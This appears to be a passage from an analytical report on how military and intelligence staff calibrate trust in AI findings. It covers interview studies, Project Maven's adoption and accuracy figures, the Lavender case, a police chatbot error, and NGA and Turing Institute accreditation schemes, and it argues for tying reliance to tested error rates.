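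Dorton's interviews cannot give the real ratio because he did not measure how reliable the tools were. The ratio probably depends on what the users did. Analysts can improve the training data by warning developers that local launchers are usually under netting, but comments only on menus and colours may make the tool pleasanter to use without making its findings more accurate.

When a tool has good test results, users' involvement in building it can add almost no further evidence of its accuracy. For example, if developers have tested a detector on 300 independent images from an analyst's own region, she learns little more about its accuracy from knowing who helped to build it. She might still want to know whether experienced colleagues chose the test images, since they could tell whether those images resembled the ones she works with.

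Colleagues' recommendations have similar limits. One analyst in the naval stories trusted a tool before using it because the team already used it and the analyst trusted the team. That is reasonable if the team has kept track of the tool's errors. But if each member accepted the tool because the previous one recommended it, ten recommendations are no more informative than the first. Two of Dorton's participants said that colleagues who depended on AI had lost the expertise to recognise its errors, which would make such recommendations less informative over time.

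Most analysts will never help build the tools they use. *All-Source Intelligence Analysts as Confident Consumers of AI-Enabled Outputs* argues that they need enough AI literacy to use the results confidently, but not the specialised training needed to design systems. A short account of what their colleagues tested and which failures they found would be more useful to these analysts than an assurance that users took part.

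### Turning incidents into questions for developers

In *Evidence-Based List of Exploratory Questions for Artificial Intelligence Trust Engineering (ELATE)*, Dorton and Stanley (2024) of MITRE, a non-profit US research organisation, used incidents that had changed people's trust in AI to write questions for developers. They held eight new interviews, four of them with people in defence or intelligence, and added 29 cases from earlier research and 30 from a public database of AI incidents. For each case, they asked what had changed people's trust and what the developers could have done about it. This produced 101 items, which they reduced to 53 by merging similar ones.

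One item on the list came from users who were angry that an update had removed the raw data from their display. They had used small signals in the data to notice when the AI was missing something. The item is therefore a question for developers about which raw data users might need and how to provide it without cluttering the screen.

Other items in the list published by MITRE (2024) could increase users' trust without making that trust more accurate. One user says that a sleek, organised interface would increase their trust more than anything about the algorithm. A developer who followed this advice might lead users to trust a poor model. Another user, after an incident with an AI tool, spent hours a day searching its reports for relevant information and began to use it less. But in that case, a clearer interface might have let the user find out whether the tool was still worth using.

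Dorton and Stanley's search of the incident database mainly found cases of lost trust, although they kept one about a driver who had expressed great trust in a self-driving car before dying in it. They did not test whether developers who use the list build more reliable tools or whether those developers' users have better-calibrated trust, and they say further research is needed on how to use the list.

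### Senior officials in an exercise

Hughes and colleagues, working for the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, studied people who write intelligence assessments and people who act on them. Between June 2023 and January 2024 they held interviews and focus groups with 30 analysts, assessment staff and other officials. They also ran an exercise on election security in which 16 senior officials discussed results from a fictional but technically plausible machine-learning classifier.

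The officials questioned these results much more closely than they normally question other intelligence. They generally trusted AI more to identify events than to determine causes, and all were uncomfortable with results that nobody could explain. They thought such intelligence could help them decide what to investigate, but before taking high-stakes action they wanted corroboration from sources that people could interpret.

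Their caution about causes was sensible. A classifier might correctly detect that hundreds of accounts had posted the same false claim about polling stations but have no record of whether a foreign government had organised them. Findings about events can also be unreliable, as the launcher detector's poor results over snowy woodland show.

Corroborating evidence can be easy to understand without being independent. Fake accounts could have misled both the classifier and an analyst who wrote a clear report on the same posts. An intercepted conversation between the organisers would be much stronger support.

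The exercise is weaker evidence of how much officials trust AI relative to other sources. Hughes and colleagues did not report giving a comparison group the same intelligence from a human source. They acknowledge that officials may have behaved differently because researchers were watching, and officials who knew they were discussing AI may have felt obliged to ask difficult questions. The 16 participants' opinions were also not independent, because those with technical knowledge led the discussion, which excluded others from parts of it. One participant admitted knowing too little about AI to feel confident making a decision.

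In their ordinary work, officials may not know that a judgment depends on AI. Interviewees generally thought that most final reports needed to include only a statement that AI had been used. One concern was that details about a tool could lead readers to give the tool too much weight and disregard other sources. A minister could therefore closely question a finding presented as the work of AI, but accept the same finding without comment once an analyst has worked it into an assessment.

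### What operators and decision-makers ask for

The operators in these studies often wanted to judge findings for themselves. They asked to see raw data and to learn how a system worked and where it failed. Interviewees told Hughes and colleagues that experimenting with a tool would help analysts become familiar with it, and that a record of past uses would help them judge its accuracy. However, some participants pointed out that a model built for one specific purpose may not have such a record.

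The institute's earlier study of analysts, *Human-Machine Teaming in Intelligence Analysis* (2022), found that AI could be particularly useful for sorting and prioritising large amounts of data. According to UKAuthority's *Turing Institute highlights potential of machine learning in national security intelligence*, the study also found that technical explanations focused too much on mathematics, and that how analysts handle a system's output depends heavily on their working environment. The study recommended tailoring explanations to the reader's expertise.

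Decision-makers mainly wanted assurance from other people. In the exercise, officials considered a technical expert in the room essential and wanted expert briefings before making decisions. Several also favoured a formal scheme for approving models. An expert's assurance is no better than a colleague's recommendation if the expert has not seen relevant test results.

Hughes and colleagues found disagreement about how much decision-makers should have to understand. One interviewee thought that a report had failed if its readers needed any skill to interpret it. The researchers argue that wider use of AI may require some basic technical skill, and they cite evidence given to Britain's Covid-19 inquiry that Boris Johnson struggled with statistics and graphs as prime minister.

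Analysts can reduce the skill decision-makers need by explaining what a technical limitation means for the decision. If a detector misses most launchers under netting, an operator needs its detection rates with and without netting so that she knows which images to search herself. A minister deciding whether an enemy has withdrawn needs to be told that an area without detections may still contain launchers, rather than having to infer this from the detection rates.

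### Newer tools and recent surveys

Much of this evidence concerns systems older than today's language models. Dorton and Stanley counted rule-based software as AI, and in many cases neither they nor the users knew exactly what kind of technology a tool used. *From Reliability to Fit*, a US Army War College article, argues that tested reliability is a suitable standard for models that identify enemy vehicles, because people can in principle check an identification and retrain a faulty model. It treats language models used for intelligence analysis as a different kind of problem.

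In the naval stories, a missing explanation often made people lose trust. A chatbot can fluently explain almost any answer, right or wrong, so analysts used to older tools could lose a useful warning sign.

Studies of other professions suggest that people still want to understand newer tools and check their output. In *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools* (2026), scientists and other researchers described their thoughts while they worked, which avoids some of the problems of relying on memory. Eleven of the 15 had to keep re-establishing their trust in AI tools by checking the output. They compared it with their professional experience, and one judged a statistical fit by whether it looked better or worse than fits from earlier projects. Such comparisons can expose implausible results, but they may also lead experts to reject correct findings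 that are new.

*Security Barriers to Trustworthy AI-Driven Cyber Threat Intelligence in Finance* (2026) describes interviews and surveys with people who track hackers and other digital threats to financial firms. Several had seen analysts lose confidence in AI systems after receiving alerts they did not understand. Participants also said that without clear documentation they could not defend the use of AI to auditors, which made analysts reluctant to use it. An analyst may therefore avoid a tool even if she believes it is accurate.

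The largest recent survey of security officials asked about AI in general, not particular tools. In *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed 111 specialists between April and July 2026, 87% of whom had worked for the US government. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's online summary, 21%, or about 23 people, had experience in the intelligence community, so the survey is better evidence about the wider security profession than about intelligence analysts.

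Intelligence analysis and threat prediction were chosen by 61% of respondents as among AI's greatest opportunities for the military, second to cyber defence at 73%. Many respondents wrote that AI could process far more information than people can. Almost as often, they added that people would have to check its work and guard against over-reliance. They disagreed about how far to trust AI to combine different sources. Some expected it to do this far better than people could, while others treated every result as provisional until an analyst had checked it.

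General opinions about AI are a poor guide to how someone will treat a particular finding. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares West Point cadets with the public, measures trust in AI partly by asking whether people agree with statements such as "I find artificial intelligence sinister." An officer could agree with that statement and still have good reason to trust a well-tested vehicle detector.

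Some respondents to the survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues said the US government could not assess AI systems on its own. They cited long-standing underinvestment in testing and the lack of an independent evaluation process or a reliable way to measure the abilities of the most advanced models. If they are right, the officials who brief decision-makers may be relying on what developers tell them.

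## What has been observed in systems already in use

Military and intelligence staff now rely on AI findings in wars and in daily work, where mistakes have consequences that no experiment can reproduce. Officials often publish how many people use these systems and how much time they save, but rarely how often the findings are right or how often users accept wrong ones. Without those figures, it is hard to establish whether people should rely on the systems.

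### Maven's first users

The Pentagon began Project Maven in April 2017 to find objects in drone video, because US forces were recording far more than their analysts could watch. Special operations forces in Somalia received the first algorithms at the end of 2017. The operators found the software useless and disconnected it, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026). That article reviews journalist Katrina Manson's 2026 book *Project Maven*, a history of the programme that draws on hundreds of interviews.

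In Hendrix's interview *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (2026), Manson says the software annoyed users because its markings flickered and it marked far too many things. The markings flickered because the model examined each frame of video separately and missed an object in some frames. If a model has a 90% chance of detecting a lorry in each frame, and the video runs at 30 frames a second, the marking will be missing from about three frames every second.

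The programme then sent someone who understood the work of watching drone video. This person helped the analysts with their ordinary tasks, persuaded them to try the software again and worked with them on how it displayed its findings. They considered, for example, whether it should draw a box around a person or cover them with a coloured blob, which might hide a weapon on the shoulder. Later, during a live raid, an algorithm marked someone hiding in the bushes whom no human had noticed, and some sceptics changed their minds.

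Even so, Kraus reports, more than half of Maven's detections were wrong. The analysts could still sensibly use it to decide where to look, since they could check each detection against the video. But finding the person in the bushes was weak evidence of accuracy, because software that marks almost everything will eventually mark someone people have missed. Similarly, the helper may have made the tool more useful and more welcome without making anyone better at telling its correct detections from its wrong ones.

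### Developers at military exercises

From 2020, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps tested the Maven Smart System, a platform built mainly by Palantir. It shows detections and other data on one map and takes a proposed target through the approval steps. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes how soldiers and developers built the system together. Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one of the working sessions.

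The corps used a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, which began with simulations and ended with units firing live ammunition at practice targets. Developers and testers took part alongside the soldiers and revised the software in 90-day cycles timed to fit the exercises. The soldiers noticed that an algorithm was performing worse as the weather changed and told the developers, who quickly improved it for different conditions.

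This is better evidence for user engagement than most of the incidents that Dorton collected, because the soldiers recognised a real change in reliability and the developers responded. Exercises can also provide the outcome feedback that real operations lack. The organisers know where they put the practice targets, so a unit can count the detector's misses and false alerts. But Probasco was studying how the military built the system, and one fault that soldiers noticed cannot show how many they overlooked. Practice targets may also be easier to find than a launcher that an enemy has tried to hide.

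The corps's commander, General Michael Kurilla, judged the developers by targeting efficiency, which left them free to change their plans. By that measure they did very well. Probasco reports that a cell of about 20 people matched the performance of the more than 2,000 people in the American targeting cell during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The comparison covers the speed and volume of work, not how often either cell identified its targets correctly.

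Army leaders hope that units will eventually choose or dismiss 1,000 targets an hour. If 20 people split those targets equally, each person would have 72 seconds per target. An operator could look at an image again in that time, but could hardly wait for another satellite pass or ask a colleague who knows the area.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 was a harder test. In Bateman and Manson's *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (2026), a podcast interview, Manson says that the algorithms did badly at first because developers had not adapted them to Ukraine, snow or tanks. The Americans gathered more satellite images and had companies retrain the models overnight, partly on images of the long column of Russian tanks heading for Kyiv. Close contact with developers made these quick fixes possible. But tanks in a line on a road are fairly easy to recognise, and a model trained to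 find them could still miss tanks parked under trees. Operators could not know how far to trust each new version until someone had tested it on other images.

### From thousands of users to more than 100,000

Two products now share the Maven name, and writers often confuse their user numbers. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency runs NGA Maven, which detects objects in images and video. The Maven Smart System combines those detections with many other kinds of data, as Breaking Defense's *AI 'unchained'* (2025) explains.

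NGA Maven had 20,000 active users in May 2025, more than twice as many as in January of that year and over four times as many as in March 2024, according to a speech by Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then NGA's director (*VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*). The Maven Smart System had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, after the United States went to war with Iran. A Pentagon official gave these figures at a conference, as Jon Harper (2026) reported in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. Because NGA Maven and the Maven Smart System are different products, the 20,000 and 100,000 figures do not show a fivefold increase in users.

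In March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make the Maven Smart System a formal programme of record, with a settled place in the Pentagon's plans, by the end of the fiscal year. All US combatant commands use Maven, and it is spreading into logistics, supply and budgeting, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026). The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said Maven had already replaced six to ten older systems.

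These facts make the number of users a poor measure of trust. A soldier whose old system is gone must use the new one whether she trusts it or not. A supply officer who opens Maven to check how much ammunition a brigade has left also counts as a user, though he may never see a detection. Fast growth can also bring in people who know less about a system's faults than its early users did. Mike Clowser, who leads the U.S. Army's plan for Maven training, said the service was fielding the system so fast that it had to deliver training as quickly as possible. Soldiers who spent years with the developers at Scarlet Dragon may know when to doubt a detection in snow, but someone who received an account last month will know this only if a course or a colleague has told her.

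### Speed, acceptance and accuracy

Stanley also said that Maven had helped the United States strike 13,000 targets in Iran in 38 days, or about 340 a day. US forces struck 1,000 in the first 24 hours. Manson's reporting confirms that US forces were using the Maven Smart System, but she told Hendrix that AI is not necessarily the reason for such numbers. The totals also do not show how many of the targets were correctly identified.

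Whitworth said in his speech that nothing in targeting is more vital than telling combatants from non-combatants, but he judged the year's progress by speed rather than accuracy. He said the best measure was how quickly the models ran "inference", which means processing an image to produce a detection. The delay had fallen by 80% in a year. A shorter delay matters when a launcher may drive away, but it doesn't make a detection more likely to be correct. Whitworth put the number of detections at millions a day. If there were only one million and 2% were wrong, analysts would receive 20,000 false detections daily.

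Acceptance rates do not measure calibrated trust either. Suppose two units each receive 1,000 detections, of which 600 are correct, and each accepts 600. The first has learned where the detector fails, and accepts 560 correct detections and 40 wrong ones. The second chooses at random, and accepts 360 correct ones and 240 wrong ones. The units have the same number of users, accept the same share of detections and may work at the same speed, so only checking the detections against the truth would show that the first unit's trust is far better calibrated.

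Kraus quotes an officer from Manson's book who described agreeing with the algorithm in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." He may have been looking at images of tanks that anyone would recognise, or he may have stopped checking. The quotation is alarming, but readers cannot tell which is true without a count of the errors he let through.

The most specific public accuracy figures for Maven come from a 2024 Bloomberg article by Manson. She reported that people in the 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for the algorithms, and that the algorithms' figure fell below 30% in snow. These numbers seem to describe the share of tanks that each recognised. They don't cover false alarms, so an operator could not use them to work out how likely an alert was to be right. They are also old for software that developers revise every few months.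 AFCEA's *18th Airborne Corps' 'Tricky' AI Journey* reports that one of the corps's generals gave the wider system a "C".

On its web page *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, NGA now claims that its models "meet or exceed" human performance in detecting, classifying and tracking objects. This is quite possible, since the models have had years to improve, but the page gives no error rates or details of which objects, sensors or weather the claim covers. A commander who reads it may trust the detector more in all conditions, including snow, where he most needs to know whether the old weakness remains. NGA may well have given its users detailed test results in secret, but the public cannot tell. Manson argues that a serious debate about military AI needs concrete examples of where an algorithm is reliable and where commanders have decided not to rely on it.

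People also do less of the work than they used to. When Manson studied the Maven Smart System in 2023 and 2024, its designers counted six points where a person had traditionally taken part in a decision to strike. Software was replacing people at three of them, and at one a person had become a supervisor. A commander still made the final decision, but even a careful commander could be wrong if software had already handled the steps where someone used to notice the mistake.

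Maven now produces more than boxes on images. Manson reports that US forces in the war with Iran also used language models in the system, including Anthropic's Claude. She says the models sped up the steps between a detection and a decision but did not find the objects. A soldier's long experience of judging when the vehicle detector is wrong does not teach them when to doubt a written summary of the evidence against a target.

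### The CIA's report and its AI assistants

The CIA used AI to generate a whole report in 2025, when it had more than 300 AI projects. Its deputy director, Michael Ellis, disclosed this in a speech in April 2026, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026).

According to Semafor's account of the disclosure, nobody was involved in writing the report, while Defense One reported only that the CIA used AI to generate it. The difference matters because an officer might have chosen the sources, rewritten the instructions several times and read the result before anyone else saw it, or the software might have collected the material and sent out the report by itself. Neither outlet reported what the report was about, who read it or whether its findings turned out to be true. The disclosure is therefore evidence that the CIA was willing to try this once, but it does not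 show how reliable such reports are.

Ellis also described AI "coworkers" that the agency plans to build into all of its analytic software within two years. They will draft key judgments, edit for clarity, compare drafts with tradecraft standards and pick out trends for analysts to review. He said they "won't do the thinking for our analysts". Within ten years, he expects officers to manage teams of AI agents.

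That may be hard to guarantee for a tool that drafts key judgments, the main conclusions of an assessment. An analyst who starts with a fluent draft is in much the same position as the people in the meal-photograph experiment who saw the AI's suggestion at once. They accepted more wrong suggestions than the forced-checking groups. The agency could have the analyst write down her judgment and sources before the assistant shows its version, though this would take some time. Using the assistant to check a finished draft against the standards seems safer, but as with the MAST scorecard, a draft can meet most tradecraft rules and still be wrong about the missiles.

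In a June 2026 speech, *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*, John Ratcliffe said that buying a new technology and assessing its security had often taken the CIA three years or more, and that the agency now aimed to complete most purchases within six months. He promised to take "smart risks, experiment, and course correct", and said that good intelligence would always need human judgment. By September the agency was giving officers advanced models, Ellis said in remarks reported in MeriTalk's *CIA Seeks More Technical Workforce for China Tech Race*.

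Fixing mistakes as they arise works well when people notice them quickly. If an assistant mistranslates a name, a linguist may notice the same day. But if it slightly overstates the chance of a coup in every draft, the agency may need years of outcomes to detect the error, and will probably have replaced the model several times by then. The faster an agency adopts such tools, the more it needs to set aside some of their findings and check them deliberately.

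### Labels on machine-made products

NGA puts a "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence) notice on products made by software, according to remarks by Whitworth reported in Breaking Defense's *'No human hands'*. The notice includes an automatically filled-in table showing which steps a machine carried out, such as interpreting the image or sending out the product. Whitworth said that commanders, the defence secretary and the president needed this information to assess the product and perhaps ask more questions.

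The label solves a problem that Hughes and colleagues found in Britain, where officials may not know that an ordinary report depends on AI.

But readers also need to know how reliable the work is. The label "machine-generated" applies equally to a detection over open desert, where a detector may nearly always be right, and to one over snowy woodland, where it may often be wrong. Readers may accept or dismiss both, depending on their opinion of AI. If the label also included the system's test results for that terrain, or a note that nobody had tested it there, readers could treat the two detections differently. NGA has not published the template, which may already include some of this information.

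The label could also lead readers to trust products without it too much. An officer who clicks "accept" on 300 detections in an hour has contributed to the result, but may have barely checked them. The warning can also be lost before the intelligence reaches senior readers. If an all-source analyst uses a labelled detection in her assessment, the minister will see the label only if she repeats it.

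Whitworth said that for targeting, warning and safe navigation, a human may need to double-check the model. A label helps only if someone has the time and means to check. It would be useful to know whether commanders who see the label ask more questions, and whether they question wrong findings more often than right ones.

### What security analysts ask language models

The best public records of daily use come from cybersecurity. Many companies have a security operations centre, where analysts watch for signs that hackers have entered the network. The analysts review large numbers of alerts, most of them false, and real intruders try to look like ordinary users. This work resembles a watch officer's in several ways. Some researchers have obtained logs of what the analysts asked a language model. In interviews, analysts may misremember what they did or try to look careful, and logs avoid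 both problems.

*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of the field, cites a 2025 study of 3,090 questions that 45 analysts at one organisation put to GPT-4 over ten months. About 31% of the questions concerned computer commands, such as what a line of code found on a machine would do, and 22% were requests to write or edit text. Some analysts used the model steadily, but 41% of the conversations were one-off. Analysts averaged about seven questions a month each, so most of them probably used the model only occasionally.

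*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), a paper on an AI assistant in a working security centre, summarises the same study as showing that analysts used the model to make sense of material and kept decisions for themselves. That is encouraging, but researchers cannot tell from a log of questions whether the analysts relied too much on the answers. Suppose an analyst asks what a command does, and the model wrongly answers that it makes a routine backup when it actually copies files to a hacker. If she then closes the alert, she has made the decision herself, but because of the model's mistake. To detect over-reliance, researchers would have to identify the wrong answers and track what each analyst did with them.

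The one-off conversations are just as hard to interpret. An analyst may have stopped after one exchange because the answer was good, because it was useless or because another alert came in.

The same paper describes a study of text quality that involved 18 analysts and 50 real incidents. Summaries that a model wrote alone often left out critical details or introduced errors. Summaries that analysts and the model wrote together could take less effort and were more readable and consistent. Readability is a risky measure by itself, because people in experiments found longer answers more convincing but were no better at judging them. The omissions are the more important finding for intelligence services that plan to send out machine-written reports.

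Security staff seem wary of relying on models for the most serious decisions. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) reports interviews with 25 of them. Most valued language models for repetitive work such as reporting and summarising threat information, but a majority rejected them for detecting attacks and analysing incidents. Staff had long complained of false alarms, but as they delegated more to models, they worried increasingly about missing attacks.

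Their worry makes sense because false alarms and missed attacks produce very different feedback. An analyst who investigates a false alarm wastes an hour and learns that the model was wrong. If the model misses a real attack, she doesn't find out until the damage appears, which may be months later. A team that judges the model by the errors it sees could therefore become more confident in it while missed attacks are increasing.

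These studies provide little evidence about what happens when analysts help to build the tool. Earlier research had not followed how AI tools develop when their makers and security staff build them together over time, according to *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (2026). Security centres would be a good place to study this, because they can often confirm later whether an alert was a real attack.

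### A missile detector with a new sensor

In December 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, publicly gave rough results from a failed test of an experimental target-recognition algorithm. Its developers had trained it on data from a sensor that viewed a single missile from an oblique angle, then tested it on data from a different sensor that viewed several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said the algorithm was right about 25% of the time, although its own estimate of its accuracy was 90%, and he blamed the training data.

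In Simpson's account, the 90% was the algorithm's own confidence, though people sometimes retell the case as one in which users believed the system was 90% accurate. Nobody has reported that operators acted on its findings. The test served its purpose, since it changed the conditions, compared the results with known answers and revealed the problem to the Air Force while the algorithm was still an experiment. Simpson did not give the number of cases, so the 25% is a rough figure.

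In real use, the same error could have done great harm. Suppose the commander assigns 50 units of harm to striking a lorry by mistake and 20 to leaving a real launcher alone. If he believes the 90% estimate that the target is a launcher, the expected harm is 5 units for striking and 18 for holding back, so he strikes. If the true probability is 25%, the expected harm is 37.5 units for striking and only 5 for holding back. Checking the first sensor's results more carefully would not have revealed the error.

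### Lavender

The most serious reported case is Lavender, a system the Israeli army used in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in +972 Magazine, based on interviews with six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender rated people by how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. At its peak it had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

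According to these officers, staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that about 90% were correctly linked to Hamas. The army then approved wide use of the system's lists about two weeks into the war. Officers said they did not have to examine the underlying intelligence and often spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

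The army denied this account, saying it does not use an AI system to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts must independently verify that each target meets the requirements of international law. The officers' claims come from anonymous interviews, and outsiders cannot inspect either the system or the sample.

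If the officers are right, the sample was large enough to measure the error rate on that list to within a few percentage points. But an error rate of 10% on a list of 37,000 would mean 3,700 people wrongly marked. A person linked to Hamas was also not necessarily a lawful target, since the organisation governed Gaza and employed civilians. Abraham's sources said that the system sometimes marked police officers, civil defence workers and militants' relatives because they communicated in ways similar to militants.

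The sources also said the army changed the rating at which a person counted as a militant, at times lowering it to produce more targets. Accuracy measured from a sample at one threshold does not apply to a lower one. Suppose 90% of the 10,000 people with the highest ratings are militants, but only 60% of the next 10,000 are. If the army extends the list to both groups, the list's accuracy falls to 75%, even though the software and the original check are unchanged.

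The brief review could hardly have caught these mistakes. Checking that a target is a man exposes an error only when the system has marked a woman or a child. A male civil defence worker who shared a militant's nickname would pass. The officers reportedly knew that the system was about 90% accurate, but not which names were likely to be wrong. The accuracy figure made a quick check seem reasonable.

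Feedback after the strikes was also poor. The sources said that, to save time, the army stopped its usual assessments after attacks on low-ranking targets whom AI had marked. These assessments would not always have shown whether the dead man was a militant, but without them officers were even less likely to discover that the system was wrong more often than the sample had suggested.

### Recent cases from a naval programme and a police force

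Decision-makers can also form an impression of a system from a demonstration. The Pentagon tried to adapt Maven's algorithms so that drones could recognise Chinese warships. Manson told Bateman that in the summer of 2025 officials used a video demonstration to show the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff that the algorithms could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer. She told Hendrix that spray on a drone boat's camera could make the software lose track of a ship, and that engineers had great trouble installing the software on commercial drones.

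Nobody has reported that the chairman trusted the algorithms too much. But a video of a success shows only that a system can work, not how often it works, particularly in rough seas.

In a British case, a false AI finding reached the people making a decision. In October 2025, West Midlands Police gave a safety advisory group in Birmingham intelligence supporting a ban on fans of the football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match against Aston Villa. The intelligence referred to a match between Maccabi and West Ham that had never taken place. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, at first told a parliamentary committee that the force did not use AI and that the mistake came from a Google search. In January 2026 he told the committee that it had come from the chatbot Microsoft Copilot.

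The group presumably did not know it was reading a chatbot's output, since the chief constable himself was wrong about it months later. There is no public sign that the force had tested Copilot for this kind of research. The invented match was only one item in a larger body of material, so removing it might not have changed the decision. The correction came from outside, after journalists and members of parliament began asking questions. Outsiders could catch the error because anyone can look up whether West Ham played that day. If a chatbot invented a meeting between two foreign officials in a secret report, far fewer people could notice.

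## Rules that tie permitted reliance to tested performance

An organisation can use tests to decide in advance what staff may do with a tool's findings. Otherwise, each operator has to judge the tool by what she has seen it do. Accreditation is a formal decision that a system has passed set tests and that staff may use it for a stated purpose. The United States has begun an accreditation scheme for image detectors, and researchers have proposed a broader one for Britain.

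### The geospatial agency's accreditation scheme

NGA announced its Accreditation of GEOINT AI Models (AGAIM) in August 2024. Whitworth, then NGA's director, linked the scheme to positive identification, which means being sure what a target is before attacking it. He said a wrong identification could end in an apology on behalf of the nation or an alliance, according to DefenseScoop's *NGA launches new pilot program to standardize computer vision model accreditation* (2024). NGA hoped that everyone in the Defense Department who develops such models would eventually follow the same standards.

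In its press release, NGA (2024) said accreditation evaluates "the methodology and robustness of a program's model development and test procedures". A review of procedures can catch serious mistakes, such as a developer putting images from the same satellite pass in both the training and test sets. But a developer can follow sound procedures and still produce a detector that is right only 60% of the time over snowy woodland. An analyst needs to know that figure as well as whether the test behind it was sound.

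Other descriptions focus more on the model itself. Whitworth said the scheme addressed "just the quality of the model" and not its autonomy, according to Federal News Network's *NGA to launch $700M data labeling competition* (2024). MeriTalk (2025) says the criteria cover accuracy, reliability and security compliance. None of these accounts gives a pass mark or says whether a model NGA has approved for one sensor or region needs new approval for another. When the scheme launched, SpaceNews reported that NGA had not settled many of the details.

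NGA runs the scheme itself. Its chief AI officer is responsible for the scheme and for a course on responsible AI, according to NGA's announcement of the role. The course is for people who write or use geospatial models, and NGA asks them to sign a pledge to write and use the models responsibly. Signing may encourage care, but it doesn't show that someone can recognise a wrong detection.

By May 2025, NGA had accredited two models. Whitworth said NGA Maven used one and a partner in the intelligence community had developed the other. NGA had therefore approved a model for its own programme. The approval may be sound, but a second agency could make it more convincing by repeating part of the test on images NGA had not chosen.

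In spring 2026, NGA invited companies to submit computer-vision models for accreditation in a 90-day campaign. Accredited models count as vetted for operational use, which could help their makers win government contracts, according to SpaceNews' *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence*. SpaceWatch.Global's *GEOINT 2026* (2026) gave the closing date as 21 July. The prospect of contracts encourages companies to take part, but also to tune their models to the test. Unless NGA keeps its test images secret and replaces them regularly, models could improve on those images without improving anywhere else.

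Accreditation may help NGA's own users while giving the public little information. NGA's deputy director, Markham (2026), reported in written testimony to Congress, *National Security Space Programs*, that NGA Maven had more than 30,000 active users and had cut detection times by as much as 80% in some cases. He gave no error rates and did not mention accreditation.

### Disclosure without test results

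Under American disclosure rules, readers can learn from ODNI's citations and NGA's labels that a model contributed to a report, but not necessarily whether anyone tested the model.

NGA may soon say more about how it governs AI. In May 2026, its new director, Lieutenant General Michele Bredenkamp, promised to release an AI framework "very soon", according to Breaking Defense's *AI ‘blueprint’ coming soon to NGA to help ‘operationalize’ GEOINT* (2026). She said that people would remain involved in the decisions that matter most. She also announced an office that would take more risk in buying technology to reduce risk in operations. That could be worthwhile if slow purchasing leaves units with tools that don't work. But operators would then receive less-tested tools, so they would need clearer limits on what they may do with the early findings.

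Language models may need separate rules. NGA's 2026 campaign covered computer vision, while the Pentagon announced agreements that May with OpenAI, Google and other companies to put AI on its classified networks. A tester can check a vision model by counting how many of the vehicles it marked as launchers are launchers, but it is much harder to set a pass mark for a language model that both summarises reports and drafts forecasts.

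### The Turing Institute's proposals

In 2024, Hughes and colleagues made more detailed proposals for Britain. At that time, the British intelligence agencies had detailed policies on using AI, but the government had no agreed minimum technical standards or accreditation process for its AI systems. The study was unclassified and did not discuss how far assessment staff had already adopted AI.

Hughes and colleagues propose approving AI systems at two levels. A formal programme would check that a system meets minimum requirements for robustness, security and transparency, and that someone has recorded its biases and the steps taken against them. Each intelligence or assessment body would then decide whether the system suits a particular problem, using a process accredited by the programme. A launcher detector with general approval could therefore still need a separate decision before a unit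 used it in the Arctic.

PHIA would provide standard wording for the limitations of AI and decide when an assessment must mention AI. Hughes and colleagues do not want every use labelled, because a label might distract the reader when software merely helped an analyst find a second source for something she already knew. But the reader should know if the main judgment would not hold without the AI finding.

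They recommend presenting technical information in layers. Ministers would get a text they could follow without technical knowledge, and could ask for an annex on the system's performance and limits. But only a minority of the officials in the election exercise asked for extra technical detail, and those who know least about AI may not know what to ask for. Analysts should therefore use the main text to state any limitation that could change the decision.

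Experts from the government's network of scientific advisers could also give officials a short, optional briefing just before a high-stakes meeting. Hughes and colleagues expect that decision-makers may want less assurance as they become more comfortable with AI, and that the briefings may eventually become unnecessary. But comfort is a poor reason to stop them, because officials could become comfortable without anyone checking the findings. It would be safer to hold a briefing whenever the model, the region or the type of question is new, however experienced the officials are.

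### What a single confidence rating leaves out

The most ambitious proposal is to reduce a model's technical measures to its accuracy and past consistency, and then to one "statistical confidence" rating. Ministers might well ignore a page of error rates. But two very different tools can receive the same rating. Suppose two detectors each examine 1,000 vehicles, of which 100 are launchers:

| | Sensitive detector | Cautious detector |
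|---|---|---|
| Launchers marked | 95 | 50 |
| Other vehicles marked | 45 | 0 |
| Launchers missed | 5 | 50 |
| Overall accuracy | 95% | 95% |
| Share of marked vehicles that are launchers | 68% | 100% |

Both detectors will get the same rating if their results are equally consistent. But a minister about to accuse a government of deploying launchers should prefer the cautious detector, because everything it marked was a launcher. If she wants to know whether the launchers have left, she should prefer the sensitive one, because the cautious detector misses half of them.

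Merging accuracy and consistency into one rating also hides when a tool works well. Suppose one detector is right 90% of the time all year, while another is right 98% of the time in summer and 82% in winter. A rating that penalises inconsistency will favour the steady detector even in summer, when the other is more accurate.

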